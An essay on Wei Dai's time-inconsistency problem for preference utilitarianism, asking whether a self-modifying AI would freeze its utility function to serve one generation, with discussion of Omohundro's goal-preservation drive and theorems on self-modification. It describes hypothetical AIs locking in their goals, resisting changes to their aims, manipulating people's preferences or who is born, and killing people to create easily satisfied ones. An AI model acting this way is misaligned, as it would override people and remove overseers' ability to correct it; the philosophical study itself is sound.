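# Locking in a utility function at self-modification: whose preferences should govern the long-run future

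## The problem: three ways to count people's preferences

Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that most satisfies people's preferences, summed over people. This definition doesn't specify whose preferences to count. Populations and their preferences change, so a sum over people alive today can favour a different future from a sum over those alive in a century. The difference hardly matters in most everyday choices, but it matters a great deal for an agent that acts over very long periods and can rewrite its own aims, because such an agent could serve one generation's preferences forever. Wei Dai (2010) described this problem in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* and asked whether any form of utilitarianism avoids it.

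### Utilities, preferences and self-modification

A utility function gives a number to each possible outcome, which here means a whole history of the world, including who is born, what happens to them and when they die. An agent tries to make this number as high as it can. Because it seldom knows which history an action will bring about, it multiplies each history's number by the probability that the action leads to it, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats this expected-utility rule as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside what an agent ought to want. An agent could follow it while caring only about the number of lighthouses in Norway.

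Utilitarianism is a separate claim, despite the similar name. As the commenter mattnewport explained under Wei Dai's post, maximising expected utility describes how to decide well once a utility function is in place, while utilitarianism is a moral claim that the right function combines the utilities of all persons. Jeremy Bentham based the original version of the theory on happiness and suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* recounts how later versions generally moved towards the fulfilment of preferences.

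Under the definition in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, a preference that something be the case is satisfied if and only if it is the case. The person who holds it need not find out or feel anything. If a novelist wants her last book to find readers after her death, and it does, her preference is satisfied although she never learns of it. People can therefore have preferences about times when they no longer exist, and a preference utilitarian can keep counting those people long after they have died.

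Adding up preferences also requires a common scale. A single person's utility function has no natural unit. As LessWrong's reference page *Decision Theory* notes, the function's numbers are open to affine transformation, which means that one can multiply them all by the same positive constant, or add a constant to each, without changing the person's choices. A score of 10 for one person is therefore not automatically worth the same as a score of 10 for another. Another of the 2010 commenters, timtyler, complained that nobody had explained how to measure satisfaction so that it adds up across people. This is a fair complaint about preference utilitarianism in general, but the problem about time arises even with a common scale, so we can assume one here.

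The problem also involves self-modification, in which an agent rewrites its own decision rule. People can make promises and sign contracts, but they cannot directly edit their motives. A computer program could in principle replace its utility function and then pursue the new one just as thoroughly, which is why the agent in the 2010 post is a super-intelligent AI. The question of whose preferences to count is older and would arise even without AI.

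### From DanielLC's question to the three functions

Wei Dai recounts that in May 2007 DanielLC, a member of Felicifia, an online community for utilitarians, started from the idea that preference utilitarianism seeks a fit between what people want and how the world is. DanielLC then asked, "wouldn't it be much easier to change peoples' preferences than the universe?" Seth Baum had started Felicifia as a personal blog in September 2006 and moved it that December to its own site, which became a community forum. Only a minority of the posts from that site are still viewable, according to *Complete archive of the Felicifia forum*.

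The question matters because an agent told to maximise satisfied preferences can either change the world to fit people's preferences or change the preferences themselves. The instruction itself does not favour the first method, and the second may be far easier for a sufficiently capable agent.

Wei Dai took this up on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, on 15 January 2010. He began by writing down the utility function that DanielLC's question puts under pressure. Let w be a history of the world, and let uᵢ(w) be the utility of that history according to person i. Then

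**U(w) = the sum of uᵢ(w) over everyone who exists at any time in w.**

He used "people" to mean all morally relevant agents. He wrote that an AI with this function might kill everyone now alive and create new people whose preferences are easier to satisfy. Or it might let the present population live and use its intelligence to persuade them to be content with the universe as it is. He thought it was obvious that this "can't be what we want".

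Some of his readers were less sure about the milder of these outcomes. The cryptographer Hal Finney replied that there are probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade human beings, and that a long tradition of advice recommends learning to enjoy life as one finds it. Wei Dai answered him with an example in which an AI that isn't clever enough to persuade humanity builds a cleverer AI to advise it. The second AI modifies the first until the first is perfectly satisfied with the world as it is. Both then shut down, leaving humanity where it was. If changing the preference is as good as changing the world, the first AI has succeeded. The example requires the second AI to serve only the first one's preferences, so it is a stronger objection to satisfaction by persuasion in general than to U in particular. Nick Tarleton added that someone may be glad to have their emotions lifted and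 still not want their preferences altered, a distinction that talk of contentment tends to blur.

To block DanielLC's shortcut, Wei Dai tried a second function:

**U′(w) = the sum of uᵢ(w) over everyone alive when the agent decides.**

New people no longer add to the score, however content they would be, because they are not alive at the moment of decision. Persuasion adds nothing either, provided that the agent rates each history by the preferences people hold at that moment, not those they would have after being persuaded. This condition is necessary, but the formula does not state it explicitly.

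The repair has a cost. People die and others are born, so the list of people whose utilities enter U′ is different next year, and the agent's aims drift with the list. An agent that can foresee this and can rewrite itself has a reason, by its present aims, to stop the drift, and Wei Dai argued that it would do so by adopting a third function:

**U″(w) = the sum of uᵢ(w) over everyone alive at T0,**

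where T0 is the moment at which it modifies itself. That date is a constant. A thousand years later the agent still adds up the utilities of the people who were alive at T0, and of no one else.

The three formulas differ only in what determines whose preferences count. In U, this depends on the history being evaluated, so an agent can raise its score by choosing who will exist. In U′, it depends on the date of the decision. All the histories open to the agent on a given day are evaluated by the same people's preferences, but the set of people changes from one day to the next. U″ counts the same set of people whatever the history or date, and ignores everyone else's preferences.

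### An illustration with numbers

In this invented case, three people are alive now. Each values a future with a large wilderness preserved (P) at 10 and any other future at 0. Thirty more people will be born later, whether the wilderness survives or is replaced by cities (Q), and each of them will value Q at 10 and any other future at 0. In a third future (R), the agent prevents the thirty from being born and instead creates 1,000 people, each engineered to value whatever they find around them at 10. The land can still be built on after the original three have died, so the agent can revisit its decision then.

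| Function and date of decision | P (wilderness) | Q (cities) | R (engineered people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, at any date | 30 | 300 | 10,000 |
| U′, now | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| U′, after the three have died | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| U″, with T0 = now, at any date | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Under U, R comes out far ahead. The sum includes the zeros from the three original people, but the 1,000 contented newcomers far outweigh them. Even if each of the three rated R at minus 1,000, the total would still be 7,000, more than twenty times Q's score. The result doesn't depend on a huge population either, since 31 engineered people would outscore Q by 310 to 300. The agent could even keep the wilderness, let thirty people be born as before, and engineer them to like it. That history scores 330, which beats Q with no extra people, and it is the purest example of DanielLC's shortcut. This leaves open whether a utilitarian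 can count everyone who ever lives and still rule out engineered contentment.

With U′ the engineered people drop out and P wins, 30 to 0. The trouble comes later. Suppose the thirty are born one after another while the original three are still alive. At the third birth the totals for P and Q are level at 30 each, and at the fourth Q moves ahead. Once the three have died, P scores nothing at all, and the agent that has guarded the wilderness for decades sends in the builders. (R, which by then would mean displacing the thirty, also scores 0, because they value it at 0.)

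This reversal is an example of time inconsistency, which means ranking the same options differently at a later date without having learned anything new. Changing a plan because of new information is not inconsistent. Here, though, the agent could have known from the beginning that the thirty would be born and what they would want, and it reversed its ranking with the same information. U′ therefore fails the test for consistent preferences in Millner and Heal (2018), *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, which requires that if a plan is optimal today and the agent begins to carry it out, following it will still be optimal tomorrow.

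U′ does have a virtue, time invariance, that is easy to mistake for consistency. It applies the same rule at every date, counted from that date: add up the utilities of whoever is alive then. Part of its appeal is that no generation gets special treatment. (The formal definition of time invariance in Millner and Heal is stricter. It requires the ranking of future prospects to stay the same from one date to the next, and the ranking under U′ does not, because the people who supply it change.) The ranking under U″ never reverses, but its rule singles out one date and treats everyone born after that date differently from everyone alive on it.

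The agent in the example decides whether to rewrite itself by comparing two futures by its present standard. If it keeps U′, its later self will build the cities, and that future scores 0. If it adopts U″, the wilderness stays, and the score is 30. After the change the agent is reflectively consistent, meaning that its present standard gives it no reason to replace that standard. The future is also locked in, because the aims that govern it are fixed and later people cannot change them. The thirty live out their lives in a world they value at 0, and so does anyone after them who shares their tastes. Their number makes no difference, since even thirty billion of them would add nothing to U″.

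What gets locked in depends on when the lock-in happens. If the agent had first gained the ability to rewrite itself after the three had died, T0 would have fallen in the later period, and the same reasoning would have fixed Q forever. The example is stark because the three don't care what their successors want. Actual people often care about their descendants, and a U″ built on such people's preferences would give later generations some weight through that concern.

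### The two questions

Wei Dai told a commenter that he was not a utilitarian but had some intellectual sympathy with the view, and wanted to see its most coherent positions and hear its strongest arguments. He did not claim to have a solution. He pointed to the economist Robin Hanson, whose approach tries to include the preferences of past, future and merely possible people, and noted that Hanson had not worked out how to weigh them. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Wei Dai's November 2025 list of problems he has tried to make clear to others, still has an entry for utilitarianism and refers back to the 2010 post.

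His argument leaves two questions that need different kinds of answers. One is a question of decision theory, whether a consistent agent with U′ would really freeze its function. His reasoning looks compelling when the choice is between 30 and 0, but it relies on a particular reading of what an agent with U′ cares about when it considers the change.

The other question is ethical. If the agent would freeze its function, would that be right? Wei Dai ended his account of U″ by asking whether those alive "at some arbitrary point in time" should alone shape the whole future of the universe. He guessed that anyone drawn to utilitarianism would not want a version with that result. The highest-rated reply, from a commenter called wedrifid, simply answered "Yes" to his question of whether this was the right outcome.

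## Would a consistent agent freeze its utility function?

Wei Dai gave the argument for freezing in a couple of sentences. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The agent judges everything it could do by its present function, and rewriting its own code is one of the things it could do.
2. It foresees that its function will change, because some people will die and others will be born.
3. A later self with the changed function will steer towards a future that scores lower by the present one.
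4. The agent can prevent this by installing a function that never changes, and doing so costs less than the loss it avoids.

If all four hold, the agent should freeze.

In the wilderness example, freezing secures the wilderness (P), worth 30 by the agent's present function, and drifting leads to the cities (Q), worth 0. So the agent should give up anything worth less than 30 to freeze. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that anyone would ever be able to build on the land, the expected loss from not freezing would fall to 3, and the agent should give up no more than that.

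The third premise fails if the thirty newcomers also love the wilderness, because the later self would then protect it without a rewrite. The agent also doesn't have to freeze its function on the first day. After two births P still leads by 30 to 20, so an agent that froze its function then would still save the wilderness. After the fourth birth its function favours Q, and it no longer has a reason to save P.

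Besides births and deaths, an AI's own actions can cause drift by changing people's preferences. In the comments under Wei Dai's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed an AI that serves people's current preferences and ignores how its actions will change them. It would decide whether to industrialise a tribe by what the tribe wants now. If it went ahead, it would base its next decisions on the tribe's new, industrial preferences. Justin Shovelain asked what would keep this AI from immediately rewriting itself to serve only the current preferences, since the rewrite scores very well by those preferences. Armstrong conceded that his proposal did not work as he had hoped.

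### Omohundro's claim and a proof

The argument is closely related to Omohundro's (2008) claim, in *The basic AI drives*, that almost all capable AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist talks it into wanting to burn them, it will work against its old goal. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to protect its utility function.

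He allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because an agent has to store its function physically. An agent might have an odd function that rewards it based on the contents of the stored function. It might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use, if memory is scarce. Or it might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and show this to its enemies so that they leave it alone.

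Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the informal claim into a theorem, and found that it is false for some agents. In their model, the agent chooses two things at every step: an act in the world, and the policy or utility function that will be in charge at the next step. (A policy is a rule that selects an action for every possible history so far.) The world then returns an observation. The agent values an action by the formula

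**value = expected (utility of this step + γ × value of everything that follows),**

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. Two details are left open: which utility function scores the later steps, and which policy the agent expects to be choosing by then. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of value function by how they fill these in.

A *hedonistic* value function scores each future step by the utility function the agent will have at that step. The agent therefore maximizes this value by installing a utility function that gives everything the top score of 1. With γ at 0.9, its expected total is then 10, the maximum possible. The paper's example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it enter a command setting its utility to 1. After that, the program has no reason to play well.

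An *ignorant* value function scores the future by the agent's present utility function, but assumes that the present policy will keep choosing actions no matter what the agent installs. The agent therefore rates all rewrites of itself as equally good, and may damage itself by accident.

A *realistic* value function also scores the future by the present utility function, but it predicts later choices from the policy the agent will actually have at that point. Only an agent with this kind of value function reliably keeps its utility function unchanged. The chess program would predict that assigning every position a utility of 1 would make its future self win fewer games, an outcome that scores lower under its present utility function.

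The three kinds also differ in the wilderness example. To keep the numbers simple, the table counts only the final state of the land.

| Kind of value function | Leave U′ in place | Freeze | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 300 | 30 | Does not freeze |
| Ignorant | 30 | 30 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0 | 30 | Freezes |

The hedonistic agent scores the cities by the preferences of the thirty people who will be alive to see them, so it is willing to let its utility function drift. It would prefer a function that gives every future the top score. The ignorant agent wrongly expects its later self to keep guarding the wilderness whether or not its function drifts.

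The proof for realistic agents works forward one step at a time. It assumes that the first policy, π₁, chooses optimally by the first utility function, u₁. Suppose the policy in charge at some later step also chooses optimally by u₁. That policy chooses which policy to install next. If a candidate would do worse than π₁, by u₁, after even one possible observation, installing it has a strictly lower expected value than installing π₁, because the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero. An optimal policy won't install that candidate. Whatever it does install must therefore be optimal by u₁ as well, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

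The theorem allows harmless changes, such as faster code that makes equally good choices. It covers only the situations that the agent's own actions lead to, so a policy could contain bad instructions for situations it will never bring about. The utility function does not have to penalize self-modification, because the agent can foresee what a different goal would make it do and therefore keeps the one it has.

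### A function that changes by itself

Everitt and colleagues assume that a utility function stays the same until the agent replaces it, so a realistic agent can protect its goal by leaving its code alone. But with U′, unchanged code computes a different sum after every birth or death, because "everyone alive now" refers to different people on different days. To keep today's ranking of futures, the agent has to edit the code and replace "now" with a date.

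So the theorem covers the period after the freeze, when U″ no longer drifts and a realistic agent that has it will keep it. It does not by itself show that an agent with U′ would freeze, which depends on the comparison of 30 with 0 above. Everitt and colleagues mention one case of drift, an agent whose first utility function changes as it learns what people value. They note that a realistic agent of this kind will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

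If the agent does nothing, U′ drifts, and doing nothing would be a mistake by the goal the agent has when it chooses. Today's U′ ranks whole histories, including the part after the three original people have died. The agent can act and get P or do nothing and get Q, and today's U′ ranks P higher. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that a rational agent must preserve its goals, because an agent that changes its goal does not thereby choose its means badly. Once the old goal is gone, the agent is not failing at anything it still cares about. This is a good objection to the claim that giving up a goal is always irrational, but it has less force here because the agent still has today's U′ when it chooses between P and Q.

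### Mitchell Porter's objection

Mitchell Porter, a commenter under Wei Dai's post, rejected an earlier step of the argument. He replied that for an agent with U′ to rewrite itself in this way, "it would have to be badly programmed." The agent starts with a function of time, U′(t), and the proposal is to replace it with U″, where U″(t) = U′(0) at every time t. The two functions assign different utilities over time to the same future, and therefore different expected utilities to the same action. An agent that is maximising the time-dependent function has no reason to think that a constant one would serve it better. Porter added that "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time. It could mean the ranking that the function gives today or the whole rule that determines the ranking at each date.

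The ambiguity is real, and it helps to describe two separate agents.

One agent maximises today's U′. Each day it lists the people alive and picks the act whose entire expected history scores best by their preferences. It will make a new list tomorrow, but today it gives no weight to who will be on it. This agent freezes its utility function, for the reasons already given.

The other agent has a standing aim that the people alive in each period should govern that period. Suppose we divide the example into the time when the three are alive and the time after their deaths, and give one point for each period in which the people then alive get the land use they favour. Wilderness followed by cities earns two points. Freezing earns only one, because the thirty never get their way. This agent will therefore refuse to freeze, and will resist anyone who tries to install U″ in it. It is still time-consistent,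 since it ranks wilderness followed by cities above permanent wilderness on both dates. Who is alive in each period is a fact about the history, so the agent's aim is a fixed function of histories. The theorem about realistic agents therefore applies to it directly, and it will leave its aim unchanged.

Whether the agent takes the shortcut that Wei Dai introduced U′ to block depends on how the standing aim combines values from different dates. Porter wrote of "utility over time", which suggests adding the values of U′ at each date. Then P gets 30 + 0, Q gets 0 + 300, and the third future (R), where the people alive at the later date are the thousand engineered ones, gets 0 + 10,000. An agent built this way wouldn't freeze its utility function, but it would return to the shortcut. Giving one point per period avoids this, because a larger or more contented population earns nothing extra.

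Wei Dai defined U′ as the sum according to the people who exist when the agent decides, and he applied it to whole histories. An agent with this utility function maximises today's U′, so his argument survives the objection. Porter's charge of bad programming is still fair against anyone who wrote U′ to give each generation its say. But in that case the mistake is in U′ itself, because the agent maximises U′ as written by freezing it.

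### Binding the later self or planning around it

Economists had studied a human version of this conflict decades earlier. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over time and gives less weight to pleasures the further away they are. Unless that weight falls at a constant rate, the plan that looks best today will stop looking best as its dates approach, even if everything happens as expected. Someone who doesn't notice this will be a spendthrift who keeps putting off saving.

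Someone who does notice has two strategies. One is precommitment, or binding the later self, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for deviating. The other is consistent planning, or choosing the best plan among those that the later self will follow.

Strotz gave a second case that is very close to U′. A family of brothers owns an estate, and each brother cares about his own weighted sum of all the brothers' welfare. The oldest living brother divides each year's proceeds. The oldest brother dies each year, so control passes to someone with different weights. The current head of the family can put the estate into an irrevocable trust, or he can give his favourites extra now, knowing that they will soon be out of favour. The trust corresponds to U″. Strotz didn't say which brother ought to prevail. He thought the ethical questions were "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

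When an agent can bind itself only by giving something up, it has to compare that sacrifice with what it would lose by not binding itself. People often make this comparison. Strotz mentions Christmas clubs, savings schemes that people join despite the poor returns. He also took his academic salary in twelve monthly payments, though he could have taken it in nine and earned interest.

He thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often, and he explained it by risk and uncertainty. People don't know what they will want or what opportunities will come up, so they keep their options open. This explanation applies only in part to an agent that can rewrite its aims. A person who locks money away will regret it if the roof falls in and they can't pay for repairs. An agent with U″ has fixed only its aim, so if it learns that a river is about to flood the wilderness, it can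 drop its old plan and build a dam. It could still have written the aim down wrongly, and freezing that error would be a serious mistake.

An agent might also be unable to bind itself, although Omohundro doubted that designers could ensure this. He suggested that a system given an aversion to editing its own code could build a second agent to do what it couldn't do itself, or run a new layer of software on top of the old one. An agent with U′ could, in this way, build an agent with U″ and hand over control.

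Suppose that every such route is closed, so the agent has to use consistent planning. It knows that its later self will build the cities if thirty people who want cities are alive at the time, but it can influence both who is alive and what they want. If it brings the thirty up to love the wilderness, its later self will guard the land, and the history scores 30 by today's function. If it prevents the thirty from being born, the later sum has nobody in it, so every future scores 0 and the later self has no reason to build anything. Either course does as well as a freeze. U′ gives no direct credit for changing people's preferences or their number, but an agent that cannot bind itself has an indirect reason to do both. A ban on self-modification could therefore be worse for the thirty than the freeze it was meant to prevent.

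### Changing the function to win trust

The argument so far has assumed that nobody else reacts to the contents of the agent's code. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, consider what happens when others do react, which is the third of Omohundro's exceptions. They start from the same rule as the argument for freezing, that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better as judged by its current one. They think a change will usually meet this test only if the agent cares how others treat it and those others can see at least part of its function.

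They argue that the rule can favour a change because other people respond to the change itself. If the agent kept its old function and merely behaved as the new one would recommend, it might not get the same response. Suppose an agent promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, paying her only makes the agent worse off. Alice can see this in advance, so she doesn't believe the promise and treats the agent badly. If the agent visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, Alice will believe it, and the agent comes out ahead by its original standard even after paying her.

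This does not contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that how the world responds cannot depend on the agent's modifications. That assumption fails if Alice can read code.

An agent with U′ could decide against freezing by the same reasoning. Suppose the neighbours want the thirty to have a fair chance at their cities and can inspect the agent's code. If the agent installs U″, there is an 80% chance that the neighbours will destroy the wilderness, so freezing is worth only 6 by today's function. They offer not to interfere if the agent instead installs a function that chooses between wilderness and cities by coin toss. The agent should accept, because this is worth 15. It gives later people a say only because that is better for the people alive today.

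How much this matters depends on how powerful the agent is. Miller and colleagues say that an agent far stronger than everyone around it need not worry about how others treat it, and will probably leave its utility function unchanged. Wei Dai's super-intelligent AI may well be that powerful, though perhaps not at first, when people could still switch it off.

A freeze may also be less permanent than it looks. In one of their examples, an agent that wants only paperclips allies itself with one that wants only thumbtacks, and both adopt a function that weights the two equally. Then a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens war unless the others adopt its tastes. The extra thumbtacks make this worthwhile by their mixed function, so both agree. The first agent now wants there to be no paperclips, although it judged each change to be an improvement at the time.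 It could have protected itself by adding a clause to the mixed function that ruled out any later change that was a loss by its original function. Its ally, however, worries that a later change could easily erase the first agent's new fondness for thumbtacks, and will trust it less if its earlier function has made such changes easier. An agent with U″ could lose its aim in the same step-by-step way if it met something strong enough to bargain with it.

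### When the argument holds

The argument for freezing succeeds for an agent under the following conditions:

- **Its aim is today's sum.** At each date it ranks whole histories by the preferences of the people alive on that date, and gives no independent weight to later people governing their own time.
- **It is realistic in the sense of Everitt and colleagues.** It scores the future by its present function and correctly predicts what its later self will do.
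- **The drift makes a difference.** Later populations would rank the options differently, and something that matters to present people will still be undecided when they do.
- **It can make the freeze work.** It can write the present function down accurately and make it last, at a cost below the expected loss from drifting.
- **Nothing else scores higher by the present function.** The alternatives include a compromise that wins the cooperation of others, and control over who will be born or what they will want.

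An agent that fails either of the last two conditions may leave its utility function unfrozen, but it will still have a reason to steer its later self by any other means it has.

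## The case for letting present people's preferences govern

An agent that meets all these conditions will freeze its utility function, and in the wilderness example that leaves thirty people in a world they value at 0. The commenter wedrifid called freezing the right outcome and expected better results in practice, because many people alive at T0 have altruistic preferences that include people not yet born. The commenter also thought U″ was coherent enough to build without a catastrophic or absurd result.

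wedrifid endorsed this without being a utilitarian. wedrifid's own moral view was that the universe should satisfy wedrifid's preferences, with altruism and cooperation following from those preferences. jimmy, another commenter under Wei Dai's post, reasoned similarly. An AI that maximises jimmy's utility already gives other people whatever weight jimmy wants them to have, and any further weight would dilute its efforts. The remaining reason to include other people's preferences is cooperation, which makes the project more likely to succeed. On this view the designers should average over the people they can easily trade with, and the easiest are those alive at the time.

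Kutta, also replying to Wei Dai, argued that nobody needs to add later people to the function separately, because people already care deeply about them. Adding them would second-guess what the living care about. Kutta had in mind coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully. Kutta thought that if even those improved preferences gave later people no weight, adding some would be as arbitrary as maximising the utility function of a random paperclip-maximising AI.

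This position is stronger than it first appears, because anyone who protests that the thirty deserve their cities is alive, and her protest expresses a preference about the future, so U″ counts it. U″ leaves out only the weight that no living person wants later people to have.

MugaSofer argued that freezing the preferences of one date should work fine if preference utilitarianism accurately described human morality, a premise MugaSofer didn't endorse. People alive at any date would then already want later people's preferences satisfied. MugaSofer added that humans presumably wouldn't value creating minds with other utility functions if they then had to value those minds' preferences too.

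### Preferences that nobody can know yet

Nanani gave a different reason for favouring the living: we can only guess what unborn people will want, so an AI that can't do better should give more weight to the preferences it can be certain of.

Suppose the agent counts the thirty directly but doesn't know whether they will all want wilderness (P) or all want cities (Q). If it has no evidence either way and treats the two as equally likely, the thirty add an expected 150 to each side, and the three living people decide the result, with P ahead by 180 to 150. A little evidence is enough to change that result, because Q moves ahead once the chance that the thirty will want cities passes 55%.

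Some later preferences are also easy to predict. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Parfit discusses deaths from radiation that might escape centuries from now. We can safely predict that people living then won't want to die of it. Parfit agrees that we should give less weight to predictions that are more likely to be false, as predictions about the distant future often are. But if a prediction is correct, we shouldn't care less about the outcome because it is far in the future.

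Nanani's reason also stops applying once the thirty are alive, because the agent can then ask them what they want. An agent with U″ would know their answer and still give it no weight. Not knowing what later people will want is a reason to rely on present people for now, and possibly to delay a permanent decision, but it doesn't support ignoring later people once they exist.

### Pigou's trustee and Marglin's democracy

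Economists had already argued about whose preferences count when a government pays for projects whose benefits arrive decades later. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Robinson, 1990) traces the dispute to the founders of utilitarianism.

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou distinguished what people desire from the satisfaction they get. He thought desires were usually a good enough guide to satisfaction, with an important exception for choices between the present and the future. People prefer present enjoyments to equally large future ones merely because they are present, which Pigou considered irrational. They also favor themselves over their descendants. He concluded that the state is "trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens" and should protect exhaustible natural resources, by law if necessary.

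In the 1930s and 1940s, mainstream economics in Britain and America turned from objective well-being to individuals' actual preferences. Robinson recounts that the right discount rate for public projects (the rate at which a benefit loses weight for each year of delay) came to mean the one most living citizens preferred. Otto Eckstein defended this in 1957 as an application of consumer sovereignty, the principle that individuals' own preferences should determine policy. In 1963 Stephen Marglin called Pigou's distrust of those preferences "authoritarian". He held that democratic principles required public policy to rely exclusively on the individual time preferences of society's present members.

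The charge of authoritarianism has some merit. Unborn people can't vote for their trustee or complain that the trustee has misunderstood them. An official who overrules voters on behalf of the unborn is acting on a personal opinion of what future people need, and nobody is in a position to correct it.

Parfit replies that the appeal to democracy conflates two questions: whether a community is justified in caring less about the remote effects of its policies, and whether its government should overrule a majority that thinks it is. A commitment to democracy can answer only the second. If a majority wants an aggressive war and doesn't care how many innocent foreigners die, the vote doesn't show that its indifference is justified. John Rawls, whom Robinson quotes, thought that a public decision about saving was even more open to question because the future generations it injured were absent when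 it was made. He argued that a democrat could oppose such a decision, even by civil disobedience.

I think Parfit's distinction is decisive against using democracy to show that freezing is right.

Marglin's principle also gives less support to U″ than it seems to. A government that reflects its present members will reflect different people in 2063 than it did in 1963, so it is much closer to U′. If the government of 1963 had locked its citizens' preferences into law beyond repeal, the government of 2063 would fail Marglin's test.

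### Concern that private choices hide

According to Robinson, Eckstein and Marglin thought that people have one set of preferences for private decisions and another for collective ones, and that people want a lower discount rate for public projects. They therefore proposed combining market data with evidence from political processes, instead of relying only on people's private savings to infer what they want for the future.

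Robinson places Amartya Sen's work of 1960 and 1961, which preceded Marglin's article, close to that of Maurice Dobb. Dobb accepted discounting because later people may be richer and because the future is uncertain, but not merely because consumers are impatient. In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), Sen examined the isolation paradox, in which people who won't save for the future individually would all support a rule that made everyone save.

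A hypothetical case shows how this can happen. A hundred people can each set aside $100, which will be worth $200 to later people. Each values a dollar for a later person at 10 cents and a dollar for someone else alive now at 4 cents.

- **Saving alone:** She gives up $100 to produce a benefit that she values at $20. This is a bad trade for her whatever the other ninety-nine do.
- **Saving under a law that binds everyone:** Later people receive $20,000, which she values at $2,000. She loses her own $100, and she values the $9,900 that the others give up at $396. By her own preferences she comes out $1,504 ahead.

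All hundred would vote for the law, and none would save without it. A single set of preferences explains both their private and their collective choices. Sen distinguished this isolation paradox from the assurance problem, in which each person is willing to save if the others do. Confidence in the others is enough to solve the assurance problem, but the isolation paradox requires enforcement.

Warr and Wright (1981), in *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, disputed what the paradox implies for public projects. Using a three-period model with the kind of benevolence between generations that earlier writers had assumed, they found that the market rate was the right discount rate whether or not the paradox existed. Their result is about how to evaluate projects and is compatible with all hundred people voting for the law.

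The paradox helps the case for present preferences because it means that living people may care about the future far more than their savings suggest. But if an agent infers what people want from how much each of them saves, it will conclude that they care very little about later people, and freezing its utility function will make that mistake permanent.

### How much concern is enough?

We can use the wilderness example to test the argument from altruism. Suppose a present person gives weight *a* to a later person's preferences, so that a gain of 10 for the later person is worth 10*a* to the present person. The table shows what each future is worth to one present person, depending on the kind of concern she has. In R, 1,000 engineered people replace the thirty.

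| Her concern for later people | P (wilderness) | Q (cities) | R (engineered people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| She wants the thirty to get what they will want | 10 | 300*a* | 0 |
| She wants whoever exists to get what they will want | 10 | 300*a* | 10,000*a* |
| She wants the thirty to have wilderness | 10 + 300*a* | 0 | 0 |

If she wants the thirty to get what they will want, she prefers Q to P once *a* exceeds 1/30. She can care about herself almost thirty times as much as about any one of them and still prefer the cities. The three present people don't all have to feel this way for U″ to favour Q, because U″ adds up their preferences. If two of them care nothing for later people, U″ still favours Q when the third has an *a* above 1/10.

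The more later people there are, the less present people need to care about each one for the future to be protected. With 30,000 later people instead of thirty, the threshold is 1/30,000. This is the best reply to the worry that a freeze would sacrifice many future people for the sake of a few present ones.

The reply assumes that concern grows in proportion to the number of people, but real sympathy may not. David Hume, whom Robinson quotes, observed that we sympathize much less with people remote from us than with those nearby. If a present person's concern for all later people together can never be worth more than 5 to her, she will prefer P however many of them there are. Concern that fades with time has a similar effect. At 10% a year, the rate Robinson reports US federal agencies had to use, a benefit a century away keeps only about 0.00007 of its weight. For thirty people living then,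 *a* would have to start at about 460, so she would have to care about each of them hundreds of times as much as about herself.

Altruism can also bring back the shortcut that U′ was supposed to block. If she cares equally about whoever exists, R beats P once *a* exceeds 1/1,000, and it beats Q at any positive *a*. MugaSofer's remark about creating minds applies here, because if people don't value bringing the engineered population into existence, R scores 0 and the choice is again between P and Q. Many people probably don't value it, but then their particular preferences are what rule out R. For a population that felt differently, R would score highest under U″.

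### Wanting what is good for them

The last row of the table shows where the argument from altruism fails. Suppose the three present people love their descendants and are convinced that a life near wilderness is best for them. Then the more they care about their descendants, the more strongly they favour P, which keeps the wilderness. If *a* is 1, so that they care about each later person as much as about themselves, P is worth 310 to each of them and Q is worth nothing.

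Most people's concern is probably a mixture. If 60% of hers goes to what the thirty will want and 40% to what she thinks is good for them, the threshold for Q rises from 1/30 to 1/6. If the split is even, the two parts cancel, leaving only her own 10, and no value of *a* is high enough.

Pigou's trustee might not give the thirty their cities either, because a trustee who distinguishes satisfaction from desire could decide that later people need the wilderness even if they want cities. Replacing the present electorate with a guardian of the unborn therefore doesn't guarantee that the guardian will defer to their preferences.

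Even people who sincerely want their descendants' preferences to be satisfied can have a large influence on what those preferences are. Robinson cites Mark Sagoff's point that decisions about the environment help determine future people's character and tastes. If present people keep the wilderness and bring the thirty up to love it, that future is worth 10 + 300*a* to each present person, which is 10 more than Q at every value of *a*. This is not necessarily sinister, since parents shape their children's tastes in any case, but it means that present people can defer to later preferences and still get everything they wanted.

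### Later people about whom nobody cares

Present people's preferences protect part of the near future better than the contrast between "present" and "future" people suggests. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) points out that members of different generations are alive at the same time, so a policy that discounts future welfare also discriminates against today's young. A twenty-year-old at T0 has her own reasons to care about the next sixty years, and U″ counts them. U″ protects a newborn less, because it uses the preferences people have at T0 and a newborn has none about land use.

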